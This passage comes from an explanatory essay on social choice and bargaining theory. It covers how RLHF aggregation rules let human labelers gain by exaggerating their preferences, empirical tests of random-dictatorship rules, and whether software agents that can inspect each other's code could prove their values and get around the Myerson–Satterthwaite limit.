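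The limits also explain when ordinary RLHF rewards lying. In the usual model of how people compare responses, someone who prefers A by 1 unit picks it 73% of the time, and someone who prefers it by 3 units, 95% of the time. A labeler with a mild preference can therefore gain influence by acting as if it were strong, and the more they exaggerate, the more influence they gain. If labelers always pick the response they prefer, they cannot exaggerate further, and RLHF becomes a strategy-proof vote on each query.

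This result depends on the model choosing responses at random in line with the labelers' votes. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes earlier work that treats RLHF as a Borda count, which scores each response by how many comparisons it wins. Under that rule, labelers can gain by misreporting their preferences.

Wojtowicz and colleagues used real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses to measure how much honesty reduces the total in practice. They report that the random dictatorship lost only a limited fraction of the highest total, because the cases that cause extreme losses did not arise in these data. It left some people worse off than if the model had chosen at random, but so did ordinary RLHF and the rule that maximises the total.

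These results depend on how accurate the estimated preferences are. When Wojtowicz and colleagues tested their estimates on choices they had held back, the estimates predicted 88% of the kidney choices but only 60% of the trolley choices, where guessing would get 50%. The data also can't show how much people would lie if they could gain from it.

### Agents that can prove their values

The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem assumes that a seller who values a good at 0.2 can pass for one who values it at 0.4. Software agents may be able to prevent this. If two traders could inspect each other's code and reward functions, each could prove its value instead of just stating it. Neither would then earn a rent for private information, and they could make every worthwhile trade.

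Proving a value is risky, however. If a buying agent proves that the object is worth 0.8 to it, the selling agent can demand 0.79. Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton proposed in 2023 that agents make their disclosures conditional. A buying agent might reveal its value only to a selling agent whose code commits it to revealing its own value and accepting the price midway between the two.

This requires commitments that an agent cannot break once it has the information. *Conditional Recall* (2025) calls this a fundamental problem, because parties who share information normally cannot guarantee that nobody will exploit it. It is especially serious among AI agents, which can process and use information on a large scale.

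Another difficulty is that the agent's reward function may not match its owner's values. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) points out that machine agents will often act for particular people. An owner who values an object at 0.6 can deploy a selling agent that values it at 0.65. The agent can then honestly prove its own value, which is still higher than the owner's.

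If the agents always trade at the midway price, their owners are playing the midway-price game from the first section, with reward functions as their bids. Even in that game's best equilibrium, they would miss some worthwhile trades.

More elaborate rules would not solve this, because choosing an agent is one more move in the owners' bargaining game, and the theorem covers every such game. To avoid the theorem's limit, the agents would have to prove what the object is worth to their owners. A company's agent might do this with signed contracts or cost records, but families selling their homes have no such proof of what the homes mean to them.
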